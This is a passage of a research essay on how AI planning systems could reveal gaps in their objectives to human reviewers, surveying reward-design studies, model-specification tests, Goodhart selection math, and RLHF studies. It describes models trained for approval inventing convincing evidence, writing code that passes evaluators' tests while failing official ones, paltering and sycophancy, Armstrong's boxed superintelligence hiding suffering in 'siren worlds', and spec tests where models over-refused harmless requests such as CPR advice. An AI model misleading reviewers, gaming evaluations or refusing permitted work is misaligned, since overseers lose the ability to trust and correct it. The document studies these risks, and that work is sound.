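*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of everyday knowledge. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated the appropriateness of 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

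Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages, and they were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' ratings were. When the team repeated the test in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the models. They had to predict an average, while the participants gave their own ratings, so a participant with unusual views about belching counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared norm. But predicting other people's reactions is the right task for H, and the models did it well.

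The models' mistakes are a bigger concern for plan review. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.43. It predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, and the actual average was 7.72. Models from different companies also tended to make the same errors, so officials could not rely on a second AI to catch what the first had missed.

A mismatch report also has to name the feature people would object to, and a model can predict their verdict without getting the reason right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the verdicts and reasons of models with those of human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's moral verdict in 88 to 89 percent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. But the models and the people relied on different moral grounds. In the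 care example, the AI might correctly predict that people would reject a plan with fixed hours but give the quality of the food as the reason. The officials could then hire a better cook and approve the plan without changing the hours.

The wording of a case can also change the prediction. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Positive emotions generally made models judge an action more acceptable, and negative emotions less acceptable. The effect reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models shifted less, and human annotators showed no such systematic shift. An AI that computed H from a cheerful description of the dining room could miss an objection it would have predicted from a neutral one.

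*Morality is Contextual* (2025) reports that language models used on their own matched the majority human judgement in only about 30 percent of scenarios. This doesn't contradict the figures near 90 percent, because the test concerned how context changes the judgement of an action and included small models such as Llama-8B. But it suggests that a high score on short, familiar cases is poor evidence of how a model will judge a case that depends on its circumstances, as most provisions of a care plan do.

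### What the report can deliver

A mismatch report works best when U omits a value that people would recognise at once, such as control over their own mealtimes. People have complained about losing this control in hospitals, barracks and boarding schools, so an AI trained on what people write has plenty to learn from. It can name the provision that removes this control, show a plan without it and state what would be lost by the change. The officials then only need to read the page to see what they forgot.

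Knowing where U is wrong is harder when U includes the right value but gives it the wrong weight. Suppose U does count residents' choices, but gives preventing one fall the same weight as 500 meals at a time the resident chose. A plan with fixed hours would prevent 40 more falls a year, and an alternative would allow 6,000 more chosen meals. U ranks fixed hours higher, because 40 × 500 is 20,000, which is more than 6,000. The ranking reverses if a prevented fall is worth fewer than 150 meals (6,000 ÷ 40).

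The AI can report that figure without knowing the right weight. It only needs to reasonably suspect that people would put the value below 150, and can then leave the choice to them. This is safer than reporting its own weight as if it were the people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative survey, using a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to several basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different concerns from the public and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Waiting for a more capable model may therefore not correct the weights.

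Sometimes people disagree, so there is no single weight to find. Families might want cameras in the bedrooms, and residents might hate them. If H is an average, a plan that half the people love and half detest can score the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent. A model's answers may also fail to show the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests that asked whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models matched people's overall preferences, but chose almost the same way every time where people's responses were more mixed. A useful report would give separate predictions for residents, families and staff, and let the officials decide whose objection should count for more.

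People may also have no settled view for an AI to predict. Armstrong calls such situations "morally underdefined". His favourite example is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had decided whether the president could act to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers to stop the states from leaving, while his predecessor had held that the federal government could not stop them. Each could extend existing precedents to support his answer.

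A care plan could raise this kind of question by having a machine speak to a widow with dementia in her dead husband's voice. It might calm her, and she might believe he was alive. Better predictions about her mood would not settle whether using the voice is kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about moral principles, and here the principles are in doubt. The AI can set out the considerations and offer a version of the plan without the voice. If informed reflection would not lead people to one answer, the AI can't tell the officials which version matches V.

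The AI would also have to notice that the question is open. It might describe the case in several ways and check whether its prediction changes. But the models that Saim and Jiang tested changed their verdicts where people did not, so an unstable prediction may reflect the model more than any unsettled moral question.

The report is least useful when neither the people nor the AI has thought of the value. U omits it, and so does H, because no one has expressed it or anything close enough to learn it from. The value therefore doesn't reverse the order of any two plans, and the report looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong. An AI that could predict what residents would say after five years in the housing might find an objection that nobody has made yet, but then H would include it.

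If the AI doesn't know where its objective might be wrong, it can only list large changes without claiming that anyone would mind them. It might mention that after the move nobody over 75 would live within a mile of the old market square. An official might read that and realise for the first time that it bothers her. But the plan would also change the laundry traffic, the bus timetable and the price of small flats, and the AI would have no reason to rank the change to the market square above any of these.

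## Methods that find gaps in an objective and show them to people

If an AI can list only the largest changes in a plan, its reviewers have to work out which ones matter. The AI could shorten the list if it could tell which changes people had considered when they set its objective. Researchers have built systems that do this, mostly for simulated robots on small maps. In 2025, two teams looked for similar gaps in the written rules that companies give their language models.

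### Treating the objective as evidence

An engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function (a rule that scores the robot's behaviour) includes no penalty for lava. If the robot later comes to a lava field and simply maximises its reward, it may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use Alice as the running example in *Inverse Reward Design*. They propose that the robot treat her reward function as evidence of what she wants and take into account where she expected to use it. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Alice's function is therefore good evidence about grass but none about lava.

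To make this precise, they describe each route by a list of features φ, such as how many squares of grass, dirt and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one per feature. Alice wrote the weights w̃ for an environment M̃, and the robot wants to know her intended weights w\*. It first works out φ̃, the average features of the routes it would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The probability that some candidate weights w are the intended ones is then

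P(w = w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was to begin with. The exponential is large if the behaviour Alice's function produces in her environment scores well under the candidate weights. Z̃(w) sums the same quantity over all the functions she could have written, so the candidate becomes more plausible only if her choice did well compared with the alternatives. β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is.

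Because M̃ contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ would be zero for any function Alice might have written. Two candidates that differ only in their lava weight, −10 in one and 0 in the other, therefore get the same exponential and the same Z̃. If they were equally likely under the robot's prior, they remain equally likely under its posterior.

The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. If it maximised its average expected reward, it would behave as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it draw a sample of candidate weights and choose a route that does well under the worst of them. Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

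They tested this in Lavaland, a grid map. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot had a feature that marked lava, it reliably avoided lava, which Alice had never mentioned. It also coped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one reading it as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to the square that both sensors read as the target.

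In the care example, the officials might have written U while picturing homes they had visited, all of which let residents choose when to eat. In that case, the omission of mealtimes from U would not be evidence that the officials don't care about them. A planning oracle that knew which homes they had visited could report that the fixed dinner hour removes a choice the officials had taken for granted.

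The method would also have to report the new laundry schedule, if that had never varied either. It detects what is new to the designer, whether or not it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a cautious robot avoids a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the method well.

Two 2018 papers describe ways to get more evidence about the designer's intentions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has the system choose what to ask the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them as separate pieces of evidence. The second approach might have helped the officials, who would have been more likely to mention mealtimes if they had written one objective for a hospital ward and another for a family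 home.

### Showing people invented behaviour

People often recognise a bad outcome that they would not have thought to forbid. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this in a method called ReQueST, in which a system invents behaviour and asks a person to judge it:

1. The system makes random moves and learns a model of how its world responds.
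2. It uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the system invents new sequences to test those predictions.
4. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent starts to plan with the learned reward.

The system chooses four kinds of sequence to show:

| What the system looks for | Why it asks about it |
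|---|---|
| Behaviour on which the networks disagree most | The label will probably change their predictions |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Some of it may be bad behaviour that the networks wrongly favour |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | The person can confirm what counts as unsafe |
| Behaviour least like anything already labelled | The networks may be wrong without disagreeing |

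For each kind, it searches for the sequence τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how well the sequence fits the description in the table, and p is how likely the sequence is according to the system's model of its world. A large λ keeps the sequence realistic, while a small one allows strange sequences that may be more informative.

The sequences with the highest predicted reward are the closest to plan review, because they show a person what the system would currently choose to do. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area that also contained a trap. The example journeys started in the lower left corner and ended at the goal, and the networks wrongly predicted even higher reward further up and to the right. The first high-reward sequences therefore ended in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected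 the mistake before the agent had moved.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with an older approach in which the user labels only what the agent does in training. They then moved the agent's starting point close to the trap. With ReQueST, the networks recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. With the older approach, the networks recognised none, because the agent had rarely gone near the trap in training, and the agent failed in 75 percent of test runs. ReQueST also did better at recognising handwritten digits and at a car-racing game.

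In the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did about as well as the older approach or worse when the test conditions matched the training conditions, because real examples from the right environment were more useful than invented ones. A new kind of care system is more like the case where the conditions differ, because the officials' experience comes from homes run differently.

With this method, the planning oracle could describe the days that U ranks highest, and the officials could label them before anyone builds the housing. But Reddy and colleagues warn that people may be unable to judge behaviour whose results unfold over a long time, such as running a public transit system. The officials could easily judge a day in the housing, but not how living there for ten years would affect someone.

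### Working out what the user expected

People also choose an objective with some idea of how the AI will pursue it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user suggests climbing a ladder to get the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan. The plan is still evidence that the user wants the good leaves, because someone happy with the poor ones would have no reason to suggest the ladder.

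The robot simulates the plan in the world as the user imagines it and lists everything that would be true at the end. The user's full goal must be somewhere in that list, along with many things the user doesn't care about. To estimate whether a fact f belongs to the goal, the robot compares the length of the user's plan, C(π), with the length of the shortest plan that would achieve the stated goal and f together, C(π_f). Both lengths assume the user's beliefs about the world:

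p(f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β |C(π) − C(π_f)|)

Suppose the user's plan has six steps and β is 1. If the shortest way to make tea with good leaves also has six steps, the difference is zero and the good leaves get a weight of 1. If the shortest way to make tea and leave a spoon on the table has four steps, the spoon gets a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14, because it doesn't explain the user's extra effort. Using the ladder explains that effort just as well as the good leaves do, so the robot has to ask whether the user cares about the ladder.

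Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions. They removed one condition from each goal and gave the simulated user partly wrong beliefs. They report that the robot needed no questions in 13 problems, because it could bring about everything on the list and so was bound to satisfy the removed condition. The method did much worse on block-stacking problems, where the robot asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7 questions on one problem.

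The oracle would probably have to ask the officials many questions about the care plan. No plan can change where thousands of people live and preserve everything the officials expected, so the oracle would have to find out which expectations they would give up.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) deals with reward functions. It defines an expectation as a limit on how often a plan may lead to certain situations. For example, a user might expect that residents never miss a meal and that they go outside at least sometimes. The user accepts a reward function if every plan they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations. The function is *misspecified* if at least one of the plans that score highest under it in the real world breaks an expectation.

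With this method, the robot first works out which plans would be best if the user's beliefs were true. The user may be relying on it to avoid any situation that none of these plans leads to, and to reach any situation that all of them lead to. The robot then looks for a plan that works in the real world, avoids everything in the first group and reaches everything in the second. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the situations that cause the conflict, in the form "do I need to avoid s?"

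The officials might believe, for instance, that every care home keeps its kitchen open until nine. Under that belief, no plan would leave a resident unable to get dinner at eight, so this outcome goes on the list of things the officials may want to avoid. The real housing plan, however, causes it every evening. If the oracle can't find a plan that avoids everything on the list, it may ask whether residents must be able to get a meal at eight.

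Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on small maps where the user had wrong beliefs about obstacles, puddles or moving walkways. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, with the highest average on a map of 121 squares. Every problem took less than five minutes. An earlier method for choosing questions solved none of them within half an hour.

They also report that inverse reward design broke about one to six expectations per problem. This is weak evidence against the method, because they tested a modified version that could not ask questions and skipped the method's main step, calculating the probability of each candidate reward.

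Their more interesting objection is theoretical, that there may be no single "true" reward for the robot to recover. In their example, a user wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is wrong about which switch leads there. Any reward function that looks right to the user therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch. This happens because the user can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. The example is a good argument for asking people about outcomes, since an official who rewards "kitchen staff on duty" may be wrong about whether this means that residents can eat.

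### Tests of written specifications

Companies that build language models write *model specifications*, or constitutions, which describe how the models should behave, and use these documents in training. A specification is an attempt to write down part of V in ordinary language. It can omit things, as a reward function can, and its rules can also contradict one another.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems by finding requests on which models disagree. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, reasoned that models are more likely to respond differently where their rules are unclear.

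The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user with half an hour before a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values, which gave them more than 410,000 usable requests.

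Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, or spread, of these scores, and counted 1.5 or more as high. If three models scored 5 on honesty and two scored 1, for example, the spread would be about 2. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

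To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies acted as judges and decided by majority vote. An answer failed if they found it non-compliant or could not tell:

| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
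|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most useful for finding gaps. If five models give quite different answers and all of them fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. But five models can also all break a good rule, so the researchers read examples to find out what had gone wrong.

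Some requests exposed a contradiction in the specification. When a user asked for information that had legitimate research uses but carried some risk, answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". Other requests exposed a gap. When a user in danger asked how to build a gun from household items, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The specification gave the judges no reason to prefer those more helpful answers.

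A search for disagreement misses problems that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with the specification, under which models should present any point of view and, in a similar example, help a tobacco company. Because the models agreed, only the check against the specification revealed the conflict. Models also tend to make the same mistakes about everyday social norms, so searches for disagreement are likely to miss shared problems often.

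The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained nothing false. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Whether an omission makes an answer inaccurate is also unclear when an AI describes the housing plan without mentioning dinner, and a rule that requires only factual accuracy may not settle it.

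In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested specifications one statement at a time. They took 118 statements from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4.1 generate test requests for each. They kept 20 requests per statement, or 2,360 in all, and gave these to 16 models from six developers.

The main measure was how often a developer's model followed that developer's own document, as judged by a model from the same developer. Anthropic scored about 82 percent, OpenAI 76 percent and Google 64 percent. A high score means that a model's behaviour matches its own reading of the rules, but a model that misreads a rule could make the same mistake when it writes a response and when it judges one.

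A model can also score badly because the rule itself is flawed. OpenAI's specification tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. Most models scored badly on this statement. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. The rule's wording conflicted with its purpose, but someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models ignored danger.

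SpecEval would not reveal a value that the specification omits, because every test starts from a statement in the specification. Zhang and colleagues could find some of these omissions, because their list of values was much longer than any specification.

### Turning a gap into a question

Both specification studies are meant for developers, who can rewrite the rules. An assistant could also use disagreement during a task. Before writing the paragraph for the board, it could draft several answers that prioritize different values. If the drafts differed in ways that mattered, it could ask the user which they wanted.

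The wording of the question matters a great deal. In their work on goal alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that it's no use asking users whether they have listed everything they want. Nobody asking for tea would specify that it should contain water, because they can't imagine it any other way, so the robot has to raise the exception itself by asking "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Similarly, the oracle should ask the officials about dinner after half past five, not whether they want anything else from the plan.

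A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change the plan. If dinner at eight costs nothing extra, the oracle can provide it without asking. If it requires a second kitchen shift, the officials need to decide whether to pay for one, and the question should include the cost. The robots in both of Mechergui and Sreedharan's studies follow a version of this rule, since they stop asking once they find a plan that is acceptable whatever the remaining answers would be.

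A language model can ask about anything it can put into words, a great advantage over a robot with a fixed list of facts. But the fixed list lets the robot prove that it has no more questions to ask. An assistant that compares a few drafts cannot prove this, and the drafts may all omit the same thing.

### Missing features and uninformative answers

In each of these experiments, researchers had given the system some way to represent what it needed to ask about. In one version of Lavaland, the robot had no way to represent lava. A classifier sorted every square into grass, dirt or target before the robot evaluated it, and sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot did much worse than when it had the raw sensor readings, in which lava looked unusual.

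ReQueST had similar help in its digit experiment. It had to learn about the digits 0 to 4, although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. It could produce pictures of the missing digits because Reddy and colleagues had trained its picture generator on all ten. A planning oracle that models a care home only as beds, falls and staff hours could generate thousands of days for the officials to judge, but none would include a late dinner because the model leaves out mealtimes.

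The robot methods also assume the answers are informative. Inverse reward design treats the designer's mistakes as random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes and tests with people to later work. In the ReQueST and expectation alignment experiments, a program answered each question by looking up the true objective, so the results show how many questions a system needs when every answer is right.

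The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the system uses it. When a user tells the expectation alignment robot that it doesn't need to avoid some situation, the robot removes that situation from its list and doesn't ask about it again. A tired official who is asked about dinner might reply that half past five sounds fine, thinking of a single evening. The oracle would then be free to fix the dinner hour for every resident in the region for as long as the housing stands.

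## What happens when plans are selected for approval

A review can still work if reviewers make a few ordinary mistakes, like that of the tired official who accepted dinner at half past five. Reviewers' mistakes matter more when an AI compares thousands of plans and submits the one that people will like best. A plan can rank first because it is good or because people overrate it, and the search doesn't distinguish between the two. An overrated plan can therefore be selected even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

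The approval score (S) can affect which plan is chosen in several ways. Officials may ask for ten plans and pick the most attractive, or keep sending plans back until one satisfies them. A developer may train the AI on records of which plans people approved. Even an AI that ranks plans by its stated objective (U) will favour plans that people will approve if it counts a rejected plan as achieving nothing.

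### Judging a plan by its summary

Armstrong expected an AI's best plan for ending human suffering to look more like a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send to politicians than like "cure all diseases". People couldn't tell where such a list would lead, so they would judge the plan by the AI's summary of it. The AI needs some criterion for a good summary, and Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that this criterion takes over the role of the values that nobody could specify.

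Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree that it was good. A plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", could then score very well, because lobotomised people might agree with anything. Any criterion based on how people react to a summary has this weakness. Designers could train the AI on small problems where they know the right summary, but this wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans for all of humanity. Armstrong thought they could do no better than spot-check some summaries, which he considered weak protection.

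Armstrong also considered a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop it after the first death or two, so the plan would fail and the AI would not propose it. This is an advantage of review, but it means that a harmful plan can rank high only if people don't want to stop it until it's too late. Armstrong concluded that people would be asking for plans that are "ultimately seductive to the human race".

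Some readers objected that he had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could inspect. One pointed to spam filters, where the individual numbers mean little to a person but engineers know why the method works and what to adjust. Another noted that the need for approval could make plans more reasonable, since people would never accept one that kills everybody. That seems likely, but approval would remove only the harms that people can see.

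The discussion also covered two ways a planning oracle could rank plans. If a user asks for a sturdy bridge, the oracle could rank designs by how sturdy each bridge would be if built, or by how likely a sturdy bridge is to exist after the user has read the design. A misleading description can improve a design's rank only under the second rule. Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" follows the first rule, but training on people's approvals would push it towards the second.

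An accurate account can also do harm. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that scores its answers on the accuracy of what it tells the user, not on how good the outcome is for him. It tells a patient that he will soon die, and the patient kills himself. If designers scored only the outcome, the AI might tell people something false because believing it would lead them to a good result. If they scored the user's happiness, it would favour answers that persuade people to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

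### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Armstrong described a more extreme case. People have confined an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds for them to inspect. It must give honest instructions for bringing each world about, so it controls only which worlds it shows. It designs one that seems irresistible and hides enormous suffering where the inspectors won't look. Armstrong called such a world a *siren world*. The AI can hide things because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of questions, measurements and follow-up checks people could apply to it.

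He then removed the AI from the story. A search through all possible worlds will eventually reach a siren world if one is possible, even though nobody designed it. It will also reach *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but are extremely good at passing inspection, whatever else they are like.

He thought truly good worlds would rarely score highest, and asked readers to imagine two rulers competing for an outside observer's approval. One has happy people and leaves them alone. The other has puppets who can display any feeling on demand. The ruler with the puppets would win on almost any scale the observer could use, because happy people don't constantly show that they are happy.

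Armstrong gave some figures to show how a limited search could avoid the problem. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Someone draws worlds at random and picks the one that does best on inspection:

| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10^98 | 0.01 | 10^−22 |
| 10^102 | 100 | 10^−18 |
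| 10^122 | 10^22 | 100 |

The smallest search will probably find nothing acceptable. The middle one will almost certainly find an acceptable world and no deceptive one. The largest will find far more acceptable worlds, but it will also find a hundred deceptive ones, and people will choose one of those because they score highest.

Armstrong also suggested limiting the search to realistic choices. If people pick 25 important yes-or-no decisions, the combinations give 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. That is too few to include a marketing world by chance. Some of the futures are also likely to be good, because people chose decisions that matter. The method fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that aims to pass the inspection.

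The figures are illustrations, and the conclusion depends on them. If deceptive worlds were more common than acceptable ones, even a small search would tend to find them first. The argument that the best-looking world will be bad also has a gap. If looking good and being good were unrelated, the best-looking world would be about as good as an average one. Showing that it would be worse requires a reason why looking good comes at the expense of being good. In the puppet example, a possible reason is that a ruler who controls what people display has taken away their freedom. The care plan could have a similar problem if it paid for a beautiful dining room, which officials see on their visits, by cutting night staff.

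### How much of a high score is error

A simple model shows what selection does to a score. Suppose that

S = V + E

where V is the plan's value by people's intended values and E is the reviewer's error. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on the other. The standard deviation of S is then √2, or about 1.41.

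The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking of 1,000 plans therefore has an S of about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. V and E vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score. The plan's value is about 2.3, and the officials overrate it by the same amount. If the same officials judged randomly chosen plans, their errors would average zero.

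| Plans compared | S of the best-looking plan | Its V | V of the plan that is really best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Here the officials should keep searching. As they search, the plans they choose will fall further short of their scores, but the plans will also get better. If the officials' errors had a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would score about 7.2 and have a V of only 1.4, which is still better than average.

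More search keeps helping because a bell curve has *light tails*, meaning extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of values above 4 are also above 5. A plan could reach a score of 8 with a value of 4 and an error of 4, or with a value of 0 and an error of 8, but the first combination is about nine million times as likely. Very high scores therefore come mostly from plans that are both good and overrated.

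This changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1 in x³, for any x above 1. Doubling an error then makes it only eight times as rare, however large it already is. Value still follows the bell curve, so a plan with a very high score is most likely an ordinary plan with an enormous error. The average V is about 1.1 among plans that score above 4, 0.3 among those above 10, and 0.03 among those above 100. The officials would need to compare about a thousand plans to find a score above 10 and about a million to find one above 100, so the extra comparisons would leave them with a worse plan on average.

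Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of V and have a light enough tail, and V has no upper limit, the average V of plans above a bar rises without limit as the bar rises. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V returns to that of a randomly chosen plan as the bar rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means only that selection gains nothing on average, though a random plan for a region's elderly residents could be very bad.

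If the reviewers' errors depend on V, selection can do worse than chance, and raising the score required for approval can make the approved plans worse. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and average zero. Half the plans are good, with a V of 1, and easy to judge, so their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a V of −1, and hard to judge, so their errors have a standard deviation of 3. Among plans that score above 1, about two-thirds are good. Above 2, half are good. Above 5, only about one in 700 is good, because a good plan needs an error of 4 standard deviations to score that high and a bad plan needs only 2.

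In practice, more ambitious plans seem likely to be both more dangerous and harder to judge. For example, a plan that changes a whole region can do more damage than one that changes a single home, and is harder to judge. There are exceptions, such as mathematical claims with formal proofs, which can be ambitious but easy to check.

Mathematical work supports the concern but doesn't show how common such errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between a measure and its goal falls to zero very slowly as people select harder. With errors like those in the heavy-tailed example, it can become negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. In one of its cases, harder selection reduces the expected value of the goal to zero.

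Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two *reward models*, programs that learn to predict how people will rate a language model's answers. The scores for tens of thousands of random sequences and ordinary model outputs mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But both reward models were small by current standards, and the researchers think errors are probably not independent of value in practice. People who review plans may also make different errors from a program that scores short answers.

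### What training for approval does to answers

In the calculation, the officials choose from a finished list. Developers also select for approval when they train a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to like a certain kind of misleading answer, training can make the model produce more answers of that kind.

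Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

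| Task | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program.

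These results became a standard example of how training for approval can go wrong, but they are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages short. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer from the remaining text. The reward model wasn't given the passage. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct answers, but it could still reward arguments that sounded convincing.

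They reran the question task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so both changes seem to have mattered. They didn't rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators either.

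In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. In a reply included in the paper, they defended this setup by saying that many companies also have to shorten long inputs.

These results are best read as evidence about training in which the model often can't find the right answer and the reviewer can't recognise it. They don't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, and the corrected run suggests that training can improve accuracy when the model and the reviewer both have the information they need. Officials reviewing a new care system are partly in the position of the uninformed reward model, because they can read the plan and the argument for it but can't look up how the residents' lives will turn out.

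Other work has found milder effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. A planning oracle would be paltering if it praised the new dining room but left out its opening hours.

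*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can teach a model to agree with people who are wrong. If reviewers tend to prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model gives agreement higher scores, and training makes the AI agree more often. An official who believes that old people like to eat early could then receive a plan that confirms this belief. These effects concern what the AI's account of a plan leaves out or plays down, which is a separate problem from whether the stated reasons match the AI's actual reasoning.

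### How persuasive an account can be

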